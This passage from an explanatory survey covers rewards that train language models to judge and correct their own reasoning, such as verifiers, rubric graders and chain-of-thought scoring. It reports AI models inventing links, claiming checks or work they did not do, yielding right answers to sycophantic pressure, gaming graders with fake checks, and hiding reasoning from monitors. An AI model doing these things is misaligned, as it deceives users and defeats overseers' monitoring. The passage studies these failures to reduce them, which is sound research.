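Voting is a better test of whether the models can judge their own work. The smallest model wrote 32 solutions per problem, judged each one, and combined its verdicts with a vote over the answers. After the model was trained to judge, adding its verdicts to the vote raised its score slightly, from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH-500 and from 25.8% to 27.2% on Olympiad Bench. Before training, or after training to solve problems instead, adding the verdicts mostly made no difference or lowered the score.

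Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best. It raised the three models' average solving accuracy to 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%, which is 0.9 to 2.5 percentage points higher than training only to solve problems.

### Grading a proof and the model's opinion of it

These methods need a final answer that a program can compare with an answer key. Proofs have no such answer, and bad reasoning can still lead to a right one. For proofs, DeepSeek trained a grader, then rewarded a model for grading its own proofs as the grader would.

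Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs. A DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The researchers then trained a verifier to read a proof, list its faults and give a score. If *s* is the mathematicians' score and *s*′ the verifier's, the reward was

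1 − |*s*′ − *s*|,

provided that the output had the right format.

Under this reward, a verifier that correctly gives a proof a score of 0 can list faults that don't exist and still earn the full reward. A model that used this list to repair the proof would change the wrong lines.

The researchers therefore trained a second grader, the meta-verifier, to check whether the faults listed in the verifier's analysis are really there and whether they justify the score. They trained it on analyses that mathematicians had scored. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a right score with invented faults received little or no reward. The average quality of the analyses, as measured by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. Some of the rise in quality could come from the verifier learning to produce analyses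 that the meta-verifier rates highly, whether or not they are better.

The last step was to train a model to write proofs. Shao and colleagues had noticed that a model asked to write a proof and assess it tended to call the proof correct, even when the verifier easily found flaws. So they had it write a proof, an analysis of the proof's faults and a score, and used the reward

R = 0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × (quality of the analysis).

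Here *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the model's own score, and the quality of the analysis ranges from 0 to 1. The table shows the main cases.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's own score | Model's analysis | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Finds no faults | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | Lists invented faults | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | Lists the real faults | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | Finds no faults | At most 0.50 |
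| 0.5 | 0.5 | Lists the real faults | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 | Lists invented faults | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | Explains why the proof holds | 1 |

If the reward depended on the proof alone, the cases in the first three rows would all earn 0, and finding a fault would increase the reward only if the model could repair it. With this reward, an honest account of a failed proof earns 0.24, and repairing the proof earns up to 0.76 more.

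If a model can't find the mistakes in its own proofs, the 0.24 works much like credit for "I don't know". Suppose its best attempt has a 20% chance of being right. Claiming success earns 0.20 on average, while leaving a step open and admitting it earns 0.24. Claiming success earns more only when the chance of being right is above 24%.

The instructions also explain the scoring to the model. They say that it may present problems it couldn't resolve, but that the worst possible response is a wrong solution passed off as correct. They add, "You CAN'T cheat!"

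Rewarding good behaviour as well as correct answers can let accuracy fall. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on practical problems in reinforcement learning, describes a run in which an agent kept earning points for behaviour while its accuracy dropped. The book recommends giving those points only when the answer is correct. In DeepSeekMath-V2, that rule would remove the reward for admitting a failure. DeepSeekMath-V2 instead guards against the problem by rewarding a self-assessment only for being accurate and giving the proof about three times as much weight.

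### Competition results and automatic labels

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and whenever an analysis reported a fault, several rounds of meta-verification were used to decide by vote whether the fault was real. If enough confirmed analyses gave the lowest score, that score became the label. If no reported fault survived, the proof received a 1. Unclear cases went to mathematicians or were dropped. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with the experts' judgements.

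Using a great deal of computation, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit for a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best proofs to address the faults those checks reported, repeating this until a proof passed all 64 checks or it reached 16 rounds.

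These scores were remarkable in 2025, but they reflect the search as well as the training. Other results test self-assessment more directly. The researchers let the model revise its proofs of 31 shortlisted Olympiad problems until it gave itself full marks or ran out of attempts. The average score rose substantially as they allowed more attempts, up to eight. The proofs the model scored highest out of 32 were much better than the average proof. When it failed to solve a competition problem, it could usually identify the real gap in its proof.

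The verifier that did the scoring on the shortlisted problems also supplied the training reward, so only the last of these findings involves an outside judge. Shao and colleagues don't report a run without the 0.24 term, which would show how much the reward for self-assessment contributed. The verifier grades only the final proof and the analysis that follows it, so the chain of thought before them receives no direct reward.

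### When both roles make the same mistake

Every method so far depends at some point on answer keys or expert labels. Without them, a developer could treat the majority answer among a model's solutions as correct and reward agreement with it. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this reward makes the model's solutions more alike, so over time more of them agree on the same wrong answer. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%. If most solutions to the jacket problem give 96, this training teaches the model to give 96 every time.

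*CoVerRL* also trains the model to check its own solutions. After the vote, the model judges up to eight of the solutions that gave the majority answer, and the software drops the question unless the model approves most of them. The model earns rewards for accepting solutions with the majority answer and rejecting those with the least common one, with equal numbers of each. When it rejects a solution, it tries to correct it, and the correction is also scored against the majority answer.

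*CoVerRL* produced final accuracy 4.7 to 5.9 points higher than voting alone, averaged over four tests, for three models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The models also became much better at judging their own solutions. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B judged its solutions correctly 54.0% of the time before training and 86.5% after. When the model from the voting-only run was trained with *CoVerRL* instead, the share of correct rewards stayed above 90%.

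The weakness is that the vote still decides which answers the model learns to accept. If the model votes for 96 and approves 96, it earns a reward for both. The filter can help only if the model has learned from other questions to recognise the faulty step. In the smallest model, the filter went from catching 22% of wrong answers to catching nearly 50%, while rejecting about 5% of right ones. In the earlier example, where 70% of answers are right, passing such a check would raise the chance that an answer is right only to about 82%.

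Pan and colleagues also show that the arrangement is fragile. When they combined majority voting with an existing method that doesn't balance right and wrong examples, the model learned to reject nearly everything, and its final accuracy fell from around 45% to almost zero. When they removed the reasoning before each verdict, leaving only a statement that the answer was right or wrong, the verdicts became less accurate.

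DeepSeekMath-V2 faces a similar risk after its switch to automatic labels, because the same network writes the proofs, looks for faults in them and checks whether those faults are real. If the network consistently misses one kind of gap, proofs with that gap will get a label of 1, and further training will reinforce the mistake. The early expert labels and later spot checks reduce this risk, but repeating the analysis 64 times doesn't help if every repetition misses the same gap.

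### Other subjects and languages

Most of this training used mathematics, and the ability to judge answers carries over only partly to other subjects. Training with *S2R*'s outcome reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on FOLIO, a test of formal logic, from 58.1% after fine-tuning alone to 61.6%. But the model detected only 29% of its wrong attempts on FOLIO, slightly fewer than before. Ma and colleagues suggest that finding errors in a new subject may require training in that subject.

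*CoVerRL*'s results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, are also mixed. Two of the three models became much better at judging their own answers. The third, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 56.9% correct verdicts to 55.2%, although it had improved by 20 points on MATH-500.

A model may be worse at correcting the same mathematics in one language than in another. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, asked models to correct wrong solutions in English and Korean. Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 67.8% of the time in English and 34.7% in Korean. The researchers then trained three models on Korean mathematics with an outcome reward and a small reward for the right format. Afterwards they took 100 problems that each model had originally failed from each of two tests, gave them back to the model with its wrong solutions, and counted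 how often it corrected itself and reached the right answer.

| Model and test (in Korean) | Reinforcement learning alone (%) | After tuning on corrections first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 4 | 60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 6 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 7 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 10 | 70 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 29 | 68 |

In the second column, a short round of fine-tuning comes before the reinforcement learning. The examples showed a correction first in English, then in a mix of English and Korean, then in Korean. The fine-tuning changed only about 100 neurons, the network's small computing units, chosen from early layers because they matter for processing Korean. Kim, Lee and colleagues argue that the models could already correct mistakes in English, and that the fine-tuning connected Korean questions to this ability. This agrees with Gandhi and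 colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning strengthens checking mainly in models that already do some.

The effect on ordinary accuracy was much smaller. Reinforcement learning added 2.7 to 8.7 points after the tuning and 0.2 to 3.4 points without the tuning. A model may correct most of the wrong solutions returned to it and still gain little accuracy when it works alone.

### Keeping a right answer under challenge

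In conversation, a chatbot often reviews its answer because someone has argued that it is wrong. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) tested how models respond to such arguments from other models. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B often gave in, even when they had been right. Qwen ended on the right answer only 53.3% of the time when it was right and its challenger was wrong, compared with 84.1% when the challenger was right. For Gemma, the figures were 25.1% and 93.2%.

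Ordinary training with outcome rewards made first answers more accurate, but the models still gave up right answers about as often as before, and so did models trained with SCoRe. Learning to keep a right answer after a standard request for review evidently doesn't teach a model to resist a detailed but mistaken argument.

The researchers reward the model both for improving its answer and for judging answers correctly. The model answers a question, argues against its answer, judges whether the answer proposed in that argument is right, and then gives a final answer. It earns 1 point for a right first answer, 1 for a right final answer and 0.4 for a correct judgement. It loses 0.5 points if it abandons a right answer or sticks with a wrong answer after the argument proposed the right one. The argument earns no points, so the model has no reason to make it weak.

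A right final answer earns 2 points instead of 1 if both the first answer and the challenge were wrong. A model gains nothing by making a deliberate mistake first, because the best possible total in that case is 2.4 (2 + 0.4), the same as for a model that is right throughout (1 + 1 + 0.4).

Abbasloo and Cheng then had eleven leading models, none of which had been used in training, challenge the trained ones. The share of right answers given up was 25 percentage points lower for Qwen3-8B and 36 points lower for Gemma-2 9B than for models trained in the ordinary ways. The trained models' first answers did not become less accurate.

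## Grading the whole chain of thought for guessing and deception

DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier scores a proof and the model's account of its faults, but not the chain of thought that came before them. The argument for paying models to check asks for more. A grader would read everything the model wrote, compare it with the answer the user received, and deduct points wherever the model guessed, hid a doubt or claimed a check it hadn't made. The simplest version of the score would be

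R = *c* − *g* − *d*,

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *g* is the deduction for a guess and *d* is the deduction for a deception. The table applies the formula to three invented chains of thought for the jacket problem, with deductions of 0.5 for a guess and 1 for a deception.

| Case | Chain of thought | Answer to the user | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | "The shop took off 20%, so I have to add 20% back. 20% of 80 is 16, and 80 + 16 = 96." | "The jacket cost 96." | 0 |
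| Guess | "It costs 80 after the discount, so it was somewhere in the nineties. Say 96." | "The jacket cost 96." | −0.5 |
| Deception | "80 + 16 = 96. I could test this by taking 20% off 96, but I'll skip that." | "The jacket cost 96. I checked this by taking off the discount." | −1 |

An outcome reward would give all three chains 0. In the honest error, the model gives its reasons and claims nothing beyond them. In the guess, the chain contains no reason to prefer 96 to 94, yet the answer sounds certain. If the model had written "I'm not sure whether to add or divide" in the chain and then answered 96 without mentioning that doubt, this would also count as a guess, because the answer would be more confident than the reasoning. Grading the whole chain would give a lucky guess of 100 only 0.5 instead of the full point.

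A model that makes an honest error loses only the point for a right answer, so the proposal adds no pressure to fix a misunderstanding the model hasn't noticed. A strong model's remaining mistakes may often be of this kind.

### Why o1 made up links

In 2024, a user asked o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, for more references about brownies. The chain of thought, which Futurism quoted, included a plan to "provide actual or plausible links" and the reminder, "Remember, the model cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones." The answer listed a dozen references with links that apparently led nowhere. OpenAI's monitor flagged 0.8% of o1-preview's responses as deceptive. In 0.38% of responses, the chain contained some evidence that the model was aware its answer was wrong, mostly when users had asked for sources it couldn't look up.

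One explanation is that the model skipped a sanity check. Web addresses begin in a familiar way and continue with details that are hard to remember, so a model that has started one will probably guess the rest. It could still reread the address and consider whether it remembers such a page. When a critic separately asked o1-preview what people want when they request references, it answered that they generally expect valid links. So the model could have found the fault in its plan by comparing the plan with the request.

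The reward may also have favoured links that only looked right. If a grader saw the final answer but couldn't open the links, an invented link would have scored as well as a real one. OpenAI has published too little about o1's training to show whether this happened. If this explanation is right, similar behaviour should appear wherever a grader can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good. When the same critic asked o1 to prove a statement and then its opposite, it gave a "proof" of each. This fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it.

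Other readers see intent to mislead, because the chain contrasts "actual" links with "plausible" ones. But "plausible" can also mean "probably right", and models remember many addresses from their training data. The recipe site in the first link exists. OpenAI found no case of o1-preview deceiving a user for any purpose other than satisfying the request.

A grader wouldn't have to determine the model's intent. If "plausible" meant invented, the model presented invented links as real, which is deception. If it meant "probably right", the model stated a guess without saying it was unsure. It would have lost points either way, and could have kept them by telling the user that it couldn't look up links. However, if the reward caused the problem, a grader that opened the links would also have solved it, without reading the chain of thought.

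Futurism also describes o1-preview giving a confident answer after calling it uncertain in its chain of thought. Halstead and Westover document o3-mini, a later OpenAI model, claiming to have done work that it was unable to do. They point out that when a model without reasoning training makes such a claim, it may be unclear whether the cause is hallucination, sycophancy or deliberate deception. A chain of thought can help distinguish these causes, which is the main reason to grade it.

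### Marking each step

Researchers were training graders to read a model's reasoning before reasoning models existed. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared process rewards with outcome rewards on GSM8K, using a 70-billion-parameter model. Annotators read 1,560 of the model's solutions beside a reference solution and marked the first step with a major mistake. The steps before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. The researchers trained one grader on these labels and another on whether the final answer was right. They used the graders to choose among 96 solutions to each problem, and in some runs also to train the model.

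| Training | Grader that chose the solution | Wrong answers (%) | Right answers with a wrong step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Trained on answers | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | Trained on answers | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | Trained on steps | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with the grader | Trained on answers | 12.7 | 3.4 |
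| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning with the grader | Trained on steps | 12.9 | 3.8 |

After reinforcement learning on final answers, many right answers still had bad reasoning behind them. But the lowest rate of bad reasoning came from using a grader trained on answer labels, without human labels for individual steps. Its grades for individual steps matched the annotators' labels better than the answer labels it was trained on, perhaps because in these simple problems the easiest way to predict a right answer is to recognise correct steps. The differences among the last four rows are too small to mean much, since the raters often disagreed.

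This kind of labelling gives no credit for self-correction. If a model writes 96 and then "Wait, the discount applied to the original price", the correction comes after the first mistake, so it counts as incorrect. A common way of combining step scores has the same effect. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) multiplies the probabilities that each step is correct:

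score = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ.

If a chain's score is the product of its step scores, with 0.95 for a sound step and 0.1 for a mistake, four sound steps score 0.81. A chain with one mistake that the model repairs in three sound steps scores 0.09. Because no step can score above 1, adding a correction never raises the total, and a model trained on this score alone would do best to stop after its mistake. Graders can avoid this. For example, the instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025), which trains a grader for several subjects, allow a good step to correct an earlier error.

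Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI extended step labelling to harder mathematics with the PRM800K dataset. According to *MM-PRM* (2025), human experts labelled its steps, which made the labels high in quality but expensive. Later projects automated the work by having a model continue from each step many times and counting how often it reached the right answer. Such labels measure whether a step is useful, not whether the model had grounds for it. A step that guessed the right answer by luck would score highly, because nearly every continuation would end in that answer.

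### Penalising leaps to the right answer

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, built a grader to catch such leaps. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with outcome rewards. Annotators then read its solutions that reached the right answer and found six kinds of unsound reasoning. In one kind, the model tests a rule on a few cases and concludes that it always holds. In another, a false method happens to work, such as cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4. In a "miracle step", the model makes no progress and then writes the correct result without support.

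To find out where miracle steps come from, the researchers made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of problems with other faults. The researchers suspect the model remembers some answers from its training data, although this evidence is only correlational.

Their grader uses a rubric, a list of marking criteria, for each problem. They built and used it as follows:

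1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a rubric that accepts any valid method but demands, for example, an explicit link between steps.
2. Gemini scores sample solutions against the rubrics, from 0 to 10.
3. A 4-billion-parameter model learns to reproduce those scores.
4. Its score replaces the outcome reward in reinforcement learning.

The next table counts four kinds of fault in right answers after each type of training.

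| Fault | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Using an operation without checking that it is allowed | 232 | 113 |
| Unproved assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Mistakes that happened not to affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

On AIME 2024, the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts reached the right answer through sound reasoning rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini both wrote the rubrics and judged the reasoning, but its judgements agreed well with those of human experts and did not favour the rubric-trained model.

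This is good evidence that grading the reasoning can reduce unsupported leaps. It doesn't show more self-correction, which Mang and colleagues didn't measure. The last row slightly suggests less self-correction, because the model left more small mistakes uncorrected. The researchers attribute these mistakes to its longer, more detailed solutions.

Stronger models also reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions that their small model had answered correctly only through unsound reasoning. On these questions, GPT-5 gave 29 correct answers, 4 of them with unsound reasoning, and o4-mini gave 25, 12 of them with unsound reasoning. Rates on ordinary questions are presumably lower.

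### Rubrics in 2026

A single score for a whole solution treats its good and bad steps alike. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. In solutions with right answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% were right. The paper's method has a judge model link each rubric item to a step, then compares that step's score with the scores for the same step in other attempts. It keeps the outcome reward separate. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 72.5%, compared with 69.0% for a rubric score for the whole answer and 67.3% for a strong outcome-only method.

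*Genesis* (2026) takes a similar approach to questions about images, scoring steps for validity, completeness and consistency while giving the final answer priority. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) has the model propose its own criteria and keeps those that correlate with correct answers. No stronger model is needed to write them, but this method would probably discard a criterion such as "admits doubt when the reasoning fails", because answers that admit doubt are more often wrong.

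None of these rubrics was designed mainly to catch hidden doubts or false claims of checking, so the case for the full proposal still rests largely on argument. If the grader deducts enough for guessing and deception, a model that has reached a doubtful answer should look for the mistake and fix it. This can work only if the chain shows the reasoning that produced the answer, the grader recognises guesses and deception, and fixing the mistake scores higher than hiding it.

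### Whether the chain shows the real reasoning

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested this with 7,400 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one town is larger than another and whether the second is larger than the first. Each model answered every question ten times. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the release dates of two films, it answered "yes" in all 25 attempts at one question and in 23 of 25 attempts at its reverse. It gave different dates for one of the films, so that each "yes" looked justified.

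The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed the model's general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" to that type of question. An early version of the paper reported rates of unfaithful pairs of 16.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking, 7.0% for ChatGPT-4o and 5.3% for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers may have revised these figures since.

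The wording of a question might simply change which facts a model recalls. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this, but they could partly predict the lean from the models' activations before the reasoning began, which suggests that the models sometimes settled on an answer before reasoning. Boppana and colleagues' results on easy recall questions also suggest this. A grader reading one of the film chains would find no guess and no contradiction, because the problem shows up only when someone compares the two chains.

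Longer reasoning didn't always help. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate of any model tested, at 3.2%. With 64,000 tokens its rate was higher, partly because it made up reasons to answer some questions it had previously declined for lack of information.

Models can also correct themselves without showing it. In a problem about bananas, GPT-4o wrote the impossible equation *y* = 2 × *y*, then used the right relation two steps later without mentioning the change. A grader that rewards visible corrections would miss this correction, and one that looks for unsupported steps might penalise it.

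Pavel Izmailov, a New York University professor who also works with Anthropic's reasoning team, doubts that current training gives models an incentive to write faithful chains. He calls the chances "not very high" in NYU's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*

Still, graders can apply parts of the proposal using the text alone. If a model claims in its answer to have checked something but wrote in its chain of thought that it skipped the check, a grader can see the contradiction without knowing what happened inside the network. The proposal is weakest when the model has doubts it never writes down.

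### Telling a guess from a short, sound step

"80 ÷ 0.8 = 100" and "It must be 100" are about equally short, but the first is a calculation and the second is a guess. A grader can tell them apart because the calculation is easy to repeat. But in a competition problem, a sound step may skip ten lines of algebra, and the grader can't tell from the text whether the model worked them out internally or remembered the answer.

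*VersaPRM*'s instructions count a step as bad if it would take extensive effort to verify, even if it is correct. This catches guesses, but it also penalises brevity, and a model can respond by writing more lines without checking any of them.

Mang and colleagues measured their rubric grader's accuracy with the F1 score, which balances missed faults against false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect grader. The rubric grader scored 0.693, compared with 0.549 for a similar-sized model given only a description of the faults and 0.381 for an existing process reward model. Of the solutions the rubric grader gave full marks, 17.6% were unsound. A model trained against this grader would therefore often be rewarded despite a leap in its reasoning, although much less often than under an outcome reward.

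### Whether repairing the mistake pays best

Suppose a model has guessed 96 and can do one of four things. It can state the answer without hedging, add a fake check, admit that it is unsure, or work through the problem again and admit doubt if it still finds no better answer. Assume that the grader accepts 80% of fake checks and that a new attempt succeeds 10% of the time. Both figures are plausible, since one of Zhou and colleagues' judges often accepted a stronger model's mistakes and Gemini 3 Pro Preview rarely fixed its own mistakes on review. The table gives the average score under the formula above, and under a version that adds 0.5 points for reasoning that looks complete and well checked.

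| What the model does | Deductions only | Deductions and a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Gives 96 flatly | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Adds a fake check | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Admits doubt | 0 | 0 |
| Tries again, then admits doubt | 0.1 | 0.15 |

With deductions alone, trying again earns the most reward, as the proposal intends. With the bonus, the fake check earns the most unless the chance of a repair is above about 13%. The proposal is therefore more likely to work where models can already repair their mistakes, and more likely to produce fake checks on hard problems.

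With deductions alone, a model could also avoid losing points for guessing by expressing doubt about every answer, including the right ones, because admitting doubt carries no penalty. Damani and colleagues' reward prevents this because it also penalises too little confidence.

In several training runs, models found easy ways to satisfy a grader. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), a small model gained 1 point for each sentence that was faithful to a source text and lost 1 for each that was not. It began to write sentences that were correct but added nothing, and the researchers had to add a penalty for them. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, the designers deduct 0.6 points for an empty chain of thought, because a model might otherwise leave out its reasoning to avoid breaking any rule. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models can exploit systematic flaws in graders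 trained to score reasoning steps.

Xie and colleagues' results are the most relevant to self-checking, because their rubrics can give bonus points for cross-checking an answer. They counted the self-correction phrases in answers to AIME 2025 problems and the answers that looped, meaning the model kept repeating or revising steps.

| Training | Self-correction phrases per answer | Answers that looped (%) | Accuracy when looping (%) | Accuracy otherwise (%) |
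|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 56.8 | 25.9 | 16.1 |
| Rubric score for the whole answer | 25.4 | 48.1 | 24.2 | 53.4 |
| Rubric scores for each step | 14.8 | 26.5 | 42.5 | 52.8 |

Xie and colleagues regard the looping as reward hacking, in which the model adds visible checks to raise its rubric score. The rise in phrases fits that explanation, but the looping doesn't, since the untrained model looped even more. The comparison also lacks a model trained only on outcomes. Judging by DeepSeek's word counts, such a model might also have produced more of these phrases.

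One way to discourage fake checks is to give the bonus only when the final answer is right. *LongTraceRL* (2026) does this to stop models from listing names from their sources instead of reasoning about them. A model that wrongly answered 96 would then get no bonus for a fake check, but it would also get none for honestly explaining why 96 might be wrong.

OpenAI warned in March 2025 that penalising thoughts that look bad can also teach a model to stop writing them while its behaviour stays the same. However, the related paper by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, reports some benefit from scoring chains of thought when the training pressure is light.

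### Other ways to reward honest checking

Developers could leave the chain of thought ungraded and grade a separate self-assessment instead. Damani and colleagues grade the model's stated confidence, and DeepSeekMath-V2 grades the analysis the model writes after a proof, using a meta-verifier to check that the reported faults are real. The model is rewarded for assessing its answer accurately, so it has no direct reason to make the chain look better. But the self-assessment covers only the answer, not the model's claims about what it did. A model could state an accurate 60% confidence and still claim to have checked a source it never opened.

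For such claims, training could reward evidence that the check took place. For the brownie links, software could record whether the model opened each page. For the jacket, it could require the model to run the backward calculation, 96 × 0.8, and compare the result with 80. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes this approach by having a program, not a learned grader, test steps against fixed specifications. *PRO-Step* (2026) still uses a learned grader, but one that tests whether retrieved passages support each step as well as whether the logic holds. This works only when a check leaves a record, and the recorded check can still be the wrong one, as when a calculator log shows only that 80 + 16 = 96.

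Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding chains for how much information they carry about the model's own output. Their method needs no labels and no monitor to judge whether a thought is good or bad. They tested it on three models whose chains had become less informative, and all three improved. The method would help with the problem that Arcuschin and colleagues found, but it doesn't reward checking, because a chain that leads openly to 96 is highly informative about that answer even if the model never checked it.

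The last option is to leave the chain unscored and use it only for monitoring. Training would then not penalize guesses and skipped checks, but people could still find them.

### What developers have said

OpenAI and Anthropic have both presented an unscored chain of thought as worth protecting. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect people's ability to monitor chains for signs that a model intends to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* (December 2025) describes the chain as a private space in which training doesn't punish a model for "thought crimes". That month, Anthropic added a paragraph to its *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* to clarify that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought. DeepSeek's harmlessness reward for R1, by contrast, had covered the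 whole chain.

Keeping to such a policy has proved difficult. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* summarises Anthropic's disclosures. A technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and it also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error exposed a much smaller number of Opus 4.6's chains. Redwood Research argues that an audit of 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes were faulty, the chance that such an audit would miss them all is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000.

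Google DeepMind's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that scoring chains of thought in a small experimental run made them a less reliable guide to misbehaviour.

Chains may also become less useful to a grader even if nobody scores them. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers think OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, and calls preserving the ability to monitor models "a core goal" of its research. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) linked better next-word prediction and some changes in network design to better reasoning without a chain of thought. OpenAI expects chains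 to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. A model that can solve the jacket problem without writing anything down can also get it wrong that way, leaving a grader only the answer, 96, to judge.
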